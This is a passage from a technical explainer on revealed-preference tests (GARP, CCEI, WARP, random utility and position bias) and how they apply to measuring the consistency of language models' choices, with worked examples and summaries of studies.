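GARP either holds or fails, so one small slip counts as much as complete confusion. The Critical Cost Efficiency Index, or CCEI, measures how serious the violations are. It shrinks every budget to a fraction e of its size when deciding what the agent could have afforded, so a choice reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ only if

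pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ.

The CCEI is the largest e at which the violations disappear (strictly, the upper limit of such values). In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10, so the contradiction remains for any e above 0.8, and the CCEI is 0.8. Dembo and colleagues interpret a score of e to mean that the agent's mistakes waste up to a fraction 1 − e of its money, which is 20% here.

The index can understate a contradiction because breaking one link is enough to break a cycle. Suppose the agent's second pick is (3.5, 3) instead of (4, 2). That bundle costs 9.5 at the first prices, while (2, 4) still costs only 8 at the second. Shrinking the budgets by 5% breaks the cycle, so the CCEI rises to 0.95. But at the second prices, the agent still passed over (2, 4), even though its first choice revealed that it prefers that bundle to (3.5, 3) and the bundle cost 20% less.

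Andrews discusses another fault, which is that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose an agent with income 9 picks (1, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 3) at prices (2, 1). At the first prices (3, 3) also costs 9, so the first choice reveals that (1, 4) is at least as good as (3, 3). At the second prices (1, 4) costs only 6, so the second choice reveals a strict preference for (3, 3). This violates GARP, but shrinking the budgets by any amount makes (3, 3) unaffordable at the first prices and removes the violation.

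Andrews proves that random prices prevent this problem. If the researcher draws each question's prices independently from a continuous distribution, with income either fixed or drawn independently of them, exact ties of this kind have probability zero. The CCEI then equals 1 only if GARP holds. The proof also requires the agent to spend its whole budget and each choice to depend only on that question's prices and income. Fresh contexts help with the second requirement. Rounding prices and bundles to whole numbers makes exact ties possible again.

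Money-pump indices measure how much a trader could earn from the contradiction. In the first example, the trader buys (4, 2) for 8 at prices (1, 2) and sells it to the agent for 10 at prices (2, 1). The trader also buys (2, 4) for 8 at prices (2, 1) and sells it for 10 at prices (1, 2). The profit is 4 on sales of 20, so the index is 0.2. With (3.5, 3) as the second pick, the index is 0.125, while the CCEI loss is only 0.05.

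These indices are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump after a tiny change in the agent's choices. In the example with an income of 9, the index is 3/18, or about 0.17. If the second pick moves from (3, 3) to (2.9, 3.2), the violation disappears and the index falls to zero. An even smaller move in that direction would cause the same drop. Andrews prefers the CCEI for training models because it changes smoothly. He would use 1 − CCEI as a penalty for inconsistent choices, although he accepts that other objections to how economists interpret the CCEI still apply.

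### How often would a random chooser pass?

An agent with no preferences can pass the test by luck, and on two budgets it usually does. Suppose the agent picks a point at random along each of the budget lines with an income of 10. The lines cross at 3⅓ units of each good. The agent violates GARP only if its first pick has less than 3⅓ units of the first good and its second pick has more. Each of these outcomes has a probability of one third, so a random chooser violates GARP one time in nine.

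More budgets make the test stronger. Adding a budget line with equal prices through the same crossing point raises the random chooser's chance of a violation from 11% to 33%. Adding two more lines through that point, with price ratios of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, raises it to 54%. With 25 random budgets over two goods, the chance can exceed 99%.

More goods help in a different way. With two goods, any violation of GARP includes two choices that directly contradict each other. With three goods, every pair of choices can be compatible while all of them together form a cycle, as in this example with an income of 10:

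| Prices | Bundle picked | Cost of (2, 1, 2) | Cost of (2, 2, 1) | Cost of (1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 2) | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| (3, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 1) | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| (2, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 2) | 9 | 11 | 10 |

The first choice reveals a preference for (2, 1, 2) over (2, 2, 1), the second for (2, 2, 1) over (1, 2, 2), and the third for (1, 2, 2) over (2, 1, 2). No two of these preferences contradict each other, but the three together form a cycle, with a CCEI of 0.9. A test with only two goods can't detect this kind of cycle.

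In the experiment by Dembo and colleagues, every person who violated GARP also made at least one directly contradictory pair of choices, so agents that violate GARP without such a pair may be rare, at least among people. However, adding a third good made their test of expected utility theory much stronger. They simulated choosers that acted at random, except that they never preferred a clearly worse gamble, and scored how well the theory explained their choices. Over 80% of these choosers scored above 0.9 with two goods, compared with just over 20% with three.

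The benchmark also depends on what "random" means. If the chooser in the two-budget example picks at random but only from the middle half of each line, it violates GARP one time in 36 instead of one in nine. *GARP for Kids*, a 2001 experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, therefore used two benchmarks. It asked children and undergraduates to choose between bundles of crisps and juice. One simulated chooser picked every bundle with equal probability, and the other picked each bundle as often as the participants had. Their average efficiency scores, on a version of the CCEI, were 0.65 and 0.75. The second benchmark is useful for language models, whose answers often cluster around an even split.

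Andrews also suggests having a second model design budgets that target the first model's weaknesses. This could find contradictions that random budgets miss, but the researcher would have to recalculate the random benchmark for the new budgets.

### Tests on language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first test of this kind on a language model. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date, to divide 100 points between two goods in 25 budgets with random prices. Depending on the version of the test, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for the model and money for another person, or meat and tomatoes. They repeated each version 100 times.

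In each version, 81 to 95 of the 100 sets of choices satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999. People who did the same tasks averaged 0.963 to 0.985. The budgets provided a meaningful test, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. Raising the temperature hardly affected the scores, although at the highest setting about 10% of the model's responses were invalid and had to be left out.

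But the consistency depended on the wording. The original instructions stated prices as "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit", leaving the budgets unchanged, the average CCEI fell to about 0.9 in three of the four versions and to 0.70 for sharing money. The model also largely stopped responding sensibly to prices, and when sharing money it tended to buy relatively more of whichever good became more expensive. Replacing the free choice with a list of 11 options lowered the averages to between 0.78 and 0.91. People's scores fell too, but by less. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model followed patterns common in text, such as splitting evenly when the price format was unfamiliar and picking the first or last option when it saw a list.

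Results from later models varied. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models on choices about risk and sharing. The GPT and DeepSeek models scored higher than people in both areas, Qwen scored higher only on sharing, and Llama scored lower than people on risk.

Scores are comparable only when the budgets are the same. *GARP-EFM* (2026) reports data on 154 people who each faced 50 budgets. Only 13% satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI across all 154 was 0.87. Dembo and colleagues found full consistency in 16% of their participants. The participants in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had half as many chances to contradict themselves, so the people in the other two studies were not necessarily less rational.

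Seror adapted the method to moral opinions, where a higher answer is not always better. He asked 39 models five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, with answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each model answered freely once and then chose from 160 menus, each listing 100 randomly drawn sets of answers that met a restriction. In a typical menu, twice the first answer plus the other four had to equal 12, so 1, 2, 3, 2 and 3 would be allowed. Other menus doubled a different answer or measured some answers down from 5 instead of up from 0.

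For each model, Seror generated 1,000 sets of random choices from the same menus and checked how many had a CCEI at least as high as the model's. Seven of the 39 models had a higher CCEI than 95% of their random sets. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have done so. This is evidence that some models had partly consistent moral preferences, but it does not show which of the seven did.

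The seven models' scores were only 0.33 to 0.42. Seror argues that they are probably too low, because a model's preferred answer may not have been among the 100 on offer. The raw scores are also hard to compare. Llama 3.2 1B and the much larger GPT-4o both scored 0.333, but only the Llama model passed, because each was tested on its own menus and against its own random benchmark.

Several models picked "Option 1" every time, which amounts to choosing at random because the options were in random order. Seror also estimated each passing model's ideal answers and found them close to the middle of the scale. This is weak evidence of moderate views, since random picks would probably average near the middle too.

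### What a consistent set of choices leaves open

If the choices satisfy GARP, some utility function fits them, but usually many others do too. In the earlier example, the picks (4, 3) and (3, 4) do not show whether the agent would prefer (3, 3) or (8, 1). The function built from Afriat's numbers ranks (8, 1) higher. Another function that fits both picks, but gives more weight to having similar amounts of each good, ranks (3, 3) higher. Choices from more budgets narrow the set of functions that fit, but still leave more than one.

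Consistency also doesn't show that the preferences are good. When dividing money with a stranger, an agent that always keeps everything and an agent that always gives everything away both have a CCEI of 1. Andrews makes the same point about his proposed penalty, which could make a model more coherent but leave it with terrible goals. Somebody may also have chosen the agent's preferences for it. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster further trained a model to have specific attitudes to risk, and its choices then closely matched the targets.

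The agent may also be calculating an answer that will look consistent. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their experiment on economics faculty and graduate students, who knew the theory behind it. Most of them spent everything on one good because they knew that this would satisfy GARP. They said afterwards that they cared more about avoiding embarrassing mistakes than about which snacks they got. A language model's training text contains the same theory, along with many worked examples of how a consumer should divide a budget.

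The GPT-3.5 results contain a hint of this. Chen and colleagues estimated nearly the same utility function for the model in all four versions, close to √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts of the two goods. The parameter that sets the curve's shape ranged from 0.47 to 0.52 for the model and from 0.33 to 0.98 for people. A person's taste for meat over tomatoes would be unlikely to match their patience and generosity so closely.

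An agent could produce exactly this function by splitting its points in proportion to the exchange rates in the question. If one point buys 2 units of one good or 3 of the other, the agent spends 40 points on the first and 60 on the second. This rule satisfies GARP every time and requires no opinion about the goods. We can't tell from the estimates whether GPT-3.5 used this rule or had a real preference.

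Limiting the model to a one-token answer leaves no room for written calculations. Buchanan and Foster did this with twelve models, and the models' choices between financial assets were still almost perfectly transitive. But the study used short lists of assets rather than budget sets, and a model can do some arithmetic without writing it down. A stronger check is to change the goods while keeping the prices the same. A model with preferences should then usually divide its budget differently, while a model that applies a formula to the prices will divide it the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns more generally that results from these tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

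### When the agent misreads the menu

An agent with consistent preferences can fail the test if it misunderstands the question. Suppose an agent always spends 8 of its 10 points on the cheaper good and 2 on the other. If it reads the prices correctly, it picks (8, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 8) at prices (2, 1), which satisfies GARP. Now suppose it thinks a price of 2 means that one point buys 2 units. At prices (1, 2), it thinks the second good is cheaper and spends 8 points on it, which buys only 4 units. Its other 2 points buy 2 units of the first good, so it ends up with (2, 4). At prices (2, 1), it ends up with (4, 2). These are the same choices as in the first example, which have a CCEI of 0.8.

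*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) analyses this problem for menus in general. In its model, the agent turns the menu it receives into a second menu, which may leave out some options or include some that were never offered. The agent then picks its favourite from the second menu according to a fixed strict ordering.

In one of their examples, the agent prefers x to y and y to z, but mistakes x for y, y for z, and z for x. Offered {x, y}, it sees {y, z} and picks y. Offered all three, it sees all three and picks x. Adding z therefore seems to reverse its preference between x and y, although its preferences never change. Offered {y, z}, it sees {z, x} and picks x, which wasn't offered.

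The researcher can detect a systematic mix-up like this by offering each option on its own. The agent answers y when offered only x, z when offered only y, and x when offered only z, which shows how it reads each option. The researcher can then translate the other menus and recover the true ordering. Kops and Tsakas prove that this always works if the agent sees one menu as part of another exactly when it really is.

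If an agent can overlook any options on any menu, its choices may reveal nothing about its preferences. It may have noticed only the option it picked each time, so every pattern of choices is compatible with every preference ordering. The researcher then needs separate evidence of how the agent reads the questions.

To check that the model understands a budget set, the researcher can ask it in separate runs which good is cheaper or what a given bundle costs, using the same wording as in the main test. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 three questions about its instructions and the results of sample decisions, 25 times each, and it always answered correctly. This check is especially important after a change of wording, since GPT-3.5's scores could have dropped because it had trouble with the new price format. If the model misreads prices in the same way each time, the researcher can rescore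 its choices using the prices it thought it faced. In the example above, the agent believed it was buying (2, 16) and then (16, 2). At the prices it believed it faced, each bundle would have cost 17 in the other budget, so its choices satisfy GARP.

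## Finding ties and the full set of acceptable options

GARP allows ties, but lists of tasks or moral options have no prices to show which preferences are strict. If the agent picks only one option per menu, a researcher therefore cannot tell whether choices that seem to conflict come from indifference or from contradictory preferences.

Forcing an agent to pick one option also hides indecision. An indifferent agent regards two options as equally good, whereas an undecided agent doesn't rank them at all, even as equal. For example, x may be better on one measure and y on another, and the agent may have no way to weigh the two measures against each other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forcing such an agent to choose makes it look as if it ranks every pair of options but makes random mistakes, even if it is fully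 rational.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from indecision. If an agent is indifferent between a coding task and an editing task, making either one slightly shorter should lead the agent to choose it. An undecided agent may find both tasks acceptable in the original menu and still accept both when either one is shortened. Bouacida notes that transitive indifference cannot explain this pattern.

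### When a tie looks like a reversal

Write C(S) for the set of options that an agent would accept as best from a menu S. The economist Amartya Sen stated two consistency conditions for such sets:

- Alpha: if the agent accepts x from a large menu, it also accepts x from any smaller menu, drawn from the large one, that still contains x.
- Beta: if the agent accepts both x and y from a small menu, then after the menu grows it accepts both or neither.

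The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP) combines them. Suppose two menus both contain x and y. If the agent accepts x from the first and y from the second, WARP requires it to accept x from the second as well. When the researcher knows C(S) for every menu, WARP holds exactly when a complete and transitive ordering, possibly with ties, explains all of these sets.

The table applies the conditions to an agent that never accepts z.

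| Accepts from {x, y} | Accepts from {x, y, z} | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | x and y | Consistent, with a tie between x and y |
| x | x and y | Violates alpha, because y is acceptable only on the larger menu |
| x and y | x | Violates beta, because adding z separates x from y |
| x | y | Violates alpha, because y is acceptable only on the larger menu |

With only one pick per menu, the researcher may see the agent switch between x and y in any of the four rows. In the first row, an agent that breaks ties by tossing a coin will switch half the time, even though its preferences are consistent.

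The researcher could allow for ties by taking each pick to show only that nothing else on the menu was better. But then any set of picks would fit an agent that was indifferent between all the options, so the choices could never count against consistency. To test WARP properly, the researcher needs the full set of acceptable options from each menu.

### Letting the agent name several options

The most direct method is to let the agent name as many options as it likes and then give it one of them at random. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which people could choose one or more items from each menu. A person who is indifferent between two items neither gains nor loses by naming both, so they may name only one. The list therefore contains only best options but may omit some of them.

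Bouacida adds a small bonus for each option named, so a shorter list earns a smaller bonus. Suppose x and y are each worth 10 cents to the agent and z is worth 9.8. Without a bonus, naming x, y or both is worth 10 cents, so the agent may leave one of them out. With a bonus of 0.05 cents per option, naming x and y is worth 10.10 cents, while naming x alone is worth 10.05 and naming all three about 10.08, so the agent names exactly the two best options. If the bonus rises to 0.1 cents, naming all three is worth the most, about 10.23 cents, so the agent also names z and the list is too long.

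The options an agent lists without a bonus are a lower limit on the acceptable set, and the options it lists with a bonus are an upper limit. If the two lists match, the researcher has found the set. This assumes that the agent wants the bonus, that it would not list a worse option without one, and that it does not enjoy the random draw for its own sake.

Most of the 214 people in Bouacida's experiment faced every menu of tasks both with and without a bonus. For 18% of the subjects, the two lists of chosen tasks matched on every menu, and 97% of those people satisfied the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). For another 40%, the lists gave upper and lower limits on the set of acceptable tasks in every menu.

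Allowing for ties did not make people look more consistent overall. With the one-cent bonus, 40% of the sets of choices satisfied WARP, compared with 57% when people had to pick a single task. Longer lists give an agent more chances to contradict itself, and some people may break ties the same way every time, which would make their forced picks look consistent.

A language model has no obvious use for a cent. Bouacida mentions that time could be used instead of money, and a researcher could similarly give a model a few more lines of dull work for each option it leaves out. The researcher would first have to show that the model avoids such work when nothing else is at stake. It would also help to include an option that is clearly worse than the rest, because if the model names that one too, its list is not a set of best options.

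### Offering "equal" and "depends"

A simpler method is to add neutral answers to the menu. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They first asked the models to compare the values in the abstract. They then presented 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted, and ranked the values based on the actions the models chose. In some versions the models had to pick a side, while in others they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

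When the models could give neutral answers to the abstract questions, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. They differed more on the dilemmas, where the Llama models mostly still picked a side, while versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers to nearly all of them.

Allowing neutral answers changed how well models' abstract rankings matched their choices in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when both the abstract questions and the dilemmas forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer the abstract questions neutrally and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking, which suggests that many of the forced answers had been close to noise. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

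That fall does not show that the models act against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues built the rankings only from the remaining decisive answers, and some models gave too few of them for a reliable ranking. They also counted "Equal Preference" and "Depends" together as neutral, although the two can mean different things. A model might answer "Depends" to the abstract question because it always puts privacy first in one kind of case and protection first in another. A researcher looking for ties should keep the two answers separate and follow each "Depends" with more specific menus.

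This method assumes that the model gives a neutral answer when, and only when, it has no strict preference. But a model may give neutral answers because it learned in training to avoid taking sides on moral questions. Models can also fail to give a neutral answer when one is warranted. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B descriptions of preferences and asked them to compare bundles. The models almost never replied "can't decide" in the 60 comparisons where the description did not settle the answer, although they answered all 60 matching comparisons correctly when it did. These preferences were supplied in the prompt and were not the models' own, but the result shows that a model's failure to answer "can't decide" is weak evidence that it has a real ranking.

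To test completeness, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked models each question twice with the options swapped, and allowed a neutral answer. One question offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow, and the possible answers were "A", "B" and "Indifferent". A model passed if it chose the same option both times, and failed if its choice changed with the order or if it said that it could not decide. Across this test and three others, models that reasoned before answering generally scored higher than those that did not.

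A model may fail the completeness test because it has no ranking, because it favours the option in a certain position, or because it is indifferent and lets the position break the tie. Indifference is compatible with completeness, so two answers of "Indifferent" should count as a pass, but a rule that requires the same option twice would reject them.

The model reasoning that Tak and colleagues published also shows that "Indifferent" can mean something other than a tie. On the question about $100 and $105, Qwen3-8B went back and forth over the unknown interest rate without settling the matter, then answered "Indifferent", which looks more like indecision. When choosing between $20 and $30, it reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and that "Indifferent" was probably correct, but then answered "B", the $30.

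### Sampling the same menu many times

Repeated sampling needs no special answers. Balakrishnan and colleagues treat an option as acceptable if the agent picks it often enough compared with its most frequent pick. If P(x, S) is the probability of picking x from menu S, the acceptable set is

C(S) = {x in S : P(x, S) ≥ λ · max P(y, S)},

where the maximum is over all options y in S and the researcher chooses λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, only the most frequent picks qualify. At λ = 0.5, an option qualifies if the agent picks it at least half as often as the favourite, which on a menu of two means at least a third of the time. Lower values treat fewer of the rare picks as mistakes.

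The true probabilities are unknown, so Balakrishnan and colleagues exclude an option only if an acceptable option would be unlikely to get so few picks. For a menu of two, they find the largest count w such that an option exactly at the cut-off would get w or fewer picks at most 5% of the time. They then exclude any option with w or fewer picks. The table gives w for three values of λ.

| Runs | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
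|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 50 | 6 | 10 | 18 |

An option picked 3 times in 20 is therefore acceptable at λ = 0.5 but not at λ = 1. With only six runs, an option picked even once is acceptable at any λ, because the sample is too small to rule it out.

The test assumes that the runs are independent and that the probabilities stay the same throughout. Runs of a language model in fresh contexts with the same prompt and settings meet both conditions. Researchers can easily collect large samples from language models, so the result depends almost entirely on λ. With 1,000 runs and λ = 1, the method would exclude an option that the model picks 45% of the time. Researchers should therefore choose λ in advance or report the results for several values.

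The result also depends on temperature. Suppose a model picks x 30% of the time and y 70% at temperature 1, so x comes up 0.43 times as often as y. At temperature 0.5, that ratio falls to 0.18. With λ = 0.3, x and y are tied at temperature 1 but not at 0.5, although the model and the menu are the same. At temperature 0, every tie looks like a strict preference unless the scores are exactly equal.

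Near-duplicates cause another problem, which Balakrishnan and colleagues point out. Suppose an agent picks x 20% of the time from {x, y}. If the researcher adds a copy of y, the agent may still pick x 20% of the time and split the other 80% evenly between the two copies. With λ = 0.4, x is unacceptable on the smaller menu but acceptable on the larger one. The threshold produces this violation of alpha even though the agent's attitude to x hasn't changed.

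A threshold also cannot explain why the picks vary. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) analyses people's repeated choices in two ways, as ties in a stable ordering and as the result of utilities that vary at random. We can study the variation more closely in a language model's one-token answers, because we know the source of the randomness.

### Reading token scores as utilities

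Before a model picks its next token, it gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of picking that token is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling at temperature τ is exactly a random utility model, in which an agent adds random noise to the utility of each option and picks the highest total. The utilities are the language model's scores, and the noise is τ times an independent draw from a skewed Gumbel distribution. The economist Daniel McFadden developed the same random utility model for human choices in the 1970s. Researchers can read the scores directly from an open-weight model, whereas for people they have to assume a form for the noise and estimate the utilities. If a language model at temperature 1 picks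 x 60% of the time and y 40%, its score for x is higher than its score for y by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

This result does not show that the model has consistent preferences, because the scores depend on the whole prompt and an option's score can change when the menu does. Any set of probabilities above zero fits the formula if each score equals τ times the logarithm of the probability. Suppose τ = 1 and a model scores x one point above y when the menu is {x, y}, y one point above z when it is {y, z}, and z one point above x when it is {x, z}. The choices from each menu fit the random utility form perfectly, yet together they form a cycle, with each preferred option winning 73% of the time. No mixture of consistent orderings could produce those rates.

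Within one menu, the scores are always transitive because they are numbers. Before interpreting them as utilities, researchers have to check whether they stay consistent across menus. Buchanan and Foster checked this for twelve models, using investments described by expected return and risk. The table gives some of their results, with 1 as a perfect score in every column.

| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant alternatives |
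|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

The transitivity test took trios in which the model preferred x to y and y to z, and checked whether it also preferred x to z. The models did well compared with a coin flip on the third comparison, which would score 0.5. But a third of the comparisons were easy, because one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk.

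For the second test, Buchanan and Foster offered the same investment twice, as option A and as option B. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.09, meaning that one label received more than 95% of the probability on average. This bias is a serious problem for anyone looking for ties, because it makes a perfect tie look like an overwhelming preference. Buchanan and Foster regard it as harmless, since the investor gets the same investment either way.

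The third test added an investment that was worse than both of the original two. In a random utility model with fixed utilities and this kind of noise, the odds between the original two should stay the same, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in those odds, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 to about a 15-fold change. A model can therefore keep the same ranking while the strength of its preference changes greatly, which also matters for experiments that vary the attributes of options.

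Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position causes both failures. Their results give this limited support, since the two scores correlate at only about 0.24 across the twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, did very badly with identical options but fairly well when the worse investment was added.

### Telling a near-tie from position bias

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose from a menu of x and y many times, listing each option first in half the runs, and the model picks x 55% of the time. Two very different patterns of choice could produce that figure.

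| | x listed first | x listed second | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 picks x | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Model 2 picks x | 90% | 20% | 55% |

Only the first pattern resembles a near-tie. Model 1 chooses the two options about equally often in both orders, while Model 2 clearly favours one option in one order and the other when they are swapped. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) measures this instability as the gap between the highest and lowest probability of preferring an option across positions. The gap is zero for Model 1 and 70 percentage points for Model 2.

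The threshold method shows why pooling the two orders is a mistake. With λ = 0.5, both x and y are acceptable for both models in the pooled figures. If the researcher analyses the orders separately, both options remain acceptable for Model 1, but only the option that comes first is acceptable for Model 2.

Buchanan and Foster correct for position by averaging the log-odds of x over the two orders. For Model 2, the log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Their average is 0.41, which corresponds to picking x 60% of the time. Half the difference between the two log-odds is 1.79, so being listed first multiplies an option's position-corrected odds by six.

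This correction assumes that position adds the same amount to the log-odds whichever option comes first. A different assumption can give a different answer. For example, Model 2 might take the first option 70% of the time regardless of content, and otherwise pick x two thirds of the time. This would produce the same 90% and 20%, but the underlying preference for x would be 67%, not 60%.

Model 2 may still be close to indifferent and choosing by position. Buchanan and Foster counted how often seven open-weight models chose the same position after two investments swapped places. The models never did this when one investment was better on both return and risk, but they did it in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42% of pairs designed to be equally attractive. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that position bias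 is strongest when the options are close in quality.

The researcher can test how Model 2 treats a tie by offering it x against x and y against y. If it picks the first option about 86% of the time in both cases, that matches the sixfold effect on the odds and supports the corrected figure of 60%. The researcher can then make x slightly better. If the model's choices barely change in either order, the researcher learns little from them about how it values x.

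Position bias varies too much for one correction to fit all models. *BayesJudge* (2026) studied models that judged pairs of texts and found almost no bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong bias in Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second position in 794 of the 908 cases where swapping the texts exposed a bias, and the first in only one. Most of the open-weight models that Buchanan and Foster tested favoured the first option.

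The bias can also change from menu to menu. *DIAL* (2026) describes how to include order as a term in a statistical model of paired comparisons, but using a single constant for each AI model may be misleading. Buchanan and Foster estimated that, for Qwen3-8B, listing an option first raised its log-odds of being chosen by 0.30 on one set of menus but lowered them by about 1 on menus drawn at random. It is safer to run every menu in both orders, and to reword the prompt and randomise the labels as Chawla and colleagues did.

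Asking a model to explain its reasoning first may not help. Buchanan and Foster tried this with four models, and the position effect grew in all four, even relative to the models' sensitivity to the investments. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning improved consistency, but most of the reasoning models in their study had been trained to reason, while Buchanan and Foster only changed the prompt.

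If the agent's choice changes when the two options are shown in the opposite order, the researcher should record that it changed. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses a model to choose the best of several solutions, keeps a preference only if it holds in both orders and otherwise picks a winner at random. This works for a tournament, which needs a winner, but a study of preferences that did the same would record possible ties as strict preferences. Larger menus need more orders, since three options can appear in six orders and five options in 120. With five or more options, the researcher can draw orders at random, as long as each option appears equally often in each position.

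## What one choice per agent can and cannot show

Suppose a researcher gives each of 2,000 agents one menu, chosen at random from two. The results show what share of agents picks each option from each menu, but not what any one agent would pick from both, because no agent was given both. Whether an agent is consistent depends on its picks from both menus, so the researcher can usually only estimate a range for the share of agents that would contradict themselves.

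### Bounds from two crossing budgets

The earlier pair of budgets had an income of 10 and prices of (1, 2) and (2, 1). Part of each budget line lies inside the other budget. An agent that picks from this inner part of both lines violates GARP, because each time it could have bought the other bundle and had money left over. Any other pair of picks is consistent, leaving aside the point where the lines cross.

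Let a be the share of agents that would pick from the inner part of the first line, and b the share that would do so on the second. Random assignment lets the researcher estimate both shares for the whole population. If a is 70% and b is 60%, then out of every 100 agents, 70 would pick from the inner part of the first line and 60 from the inner part of the second. At most 60 agents can do both. Only 30 agents avoid the inner part of the first line, so at least 30 of the 60 must also be among the 70. In general,

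max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share of inconsistent agents ≤ min(a, b).

The table shows three populations of 100 agents that all produce the same 70% and 60%.

| Part of first line, part of second line | Fewest conflicts | Picks unrelated | Most conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner, inner (violates GARP) | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| Inner, outer | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| Outer, inner | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Outer, outer | 0 | 12 | 30 |

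Testing more agents would make the estimates of a and b more precise but would not show which column is right. The gap between the bounds equals the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b, so it is small only if nearly all agents make the same kind of choice from at least one of the menus. If a were 99% and b still 60%, the share of inconsistent agents would have to lie between 59% and 60%.

Statisticians call these Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Revealed Preferences in a Heterogeneous Population* (Hoderlein and Stoye, 2014) applied them to a British spending survey that covers different households in each period. The upper bounds on the share of inconsistent households were often above zero, but the lower bounds were not significantly above zero. The data therefore fit a population in which every household is consistent, and in many comparisons they also fit one in which some households are not.

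### Could a consistent population have made these choices?

The researcher can use the lower bound to test for inconsistency. If a + b is more than 1, some agents must be inconsistent. If it is 1 or less, a population of consistent agents could have produced the same shares.

*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2016) extends this test to any number of budgets and goods. It cuts each budget wherever another one crosses it, then lists every pattern of pieces that a consistent agent could pick. With two budgets there are three patterns: inner and outer, outer and inner, or outer both times. The test checks whether any mixture of these patterns gives the observed shares, allowing for sampling error. No mixture can give inner shares of 70% and 60%, because each consistent agent picks the inner piece at most once, so the two shares can't total more than 100%.

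If a population passes the test, its choices fit a random utility model. The model's mathematics is the same whether many agents have different fixed utilities or one agent's utility changes from choice to choice. Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to British spending data with up to five goods. No mixture of utilities fitted the estimated shares exactly, but the mismatch was small enough to be due to chance.

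Passing the test is weak evidence that the individual agents are consistent. *Non-rationalizable Individuals, Stochastic Rationalizability, and Sampling* (Im and Rehbeck, 2021) gives an example with two budgets in which 90% of people pick from the outer part of both lines and 10% pick from the inner part of both. Both a and b are 10%, so the population passes easily, even though a tenth of it violates GARP. The same shares would arise if 80% picked from the outer part of both lines, 10% from the inner part of the first line only, and 10% from the inner part of the second line only, but nobody in the real population belongs to either of those last two groups.

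More generally, a + b equals 1 plus the share of agents that pick from the inner part of both lines, minus the share that pick from the outer part of both. The test therefore misses inconsistent agents whenever at least as many others pick from the outer part of both lines, so a population can pass even if up to half of its agents are inconsistent.

A larger sample can make inconsistency harder to detect. Im and Rehbeck calculated how often a random sample would pass if one ninth of the population were inconsistent and a and b were both one third. With 10 people per budget, 96% of samples passed. With 100 per budget, practically all of them did, because larger samples bring the estimated shares closer to the true shares, which satisfy the condition. This matters for language models because a researcher who can easily collect a million runs may mistake a large sample for strong evidence.

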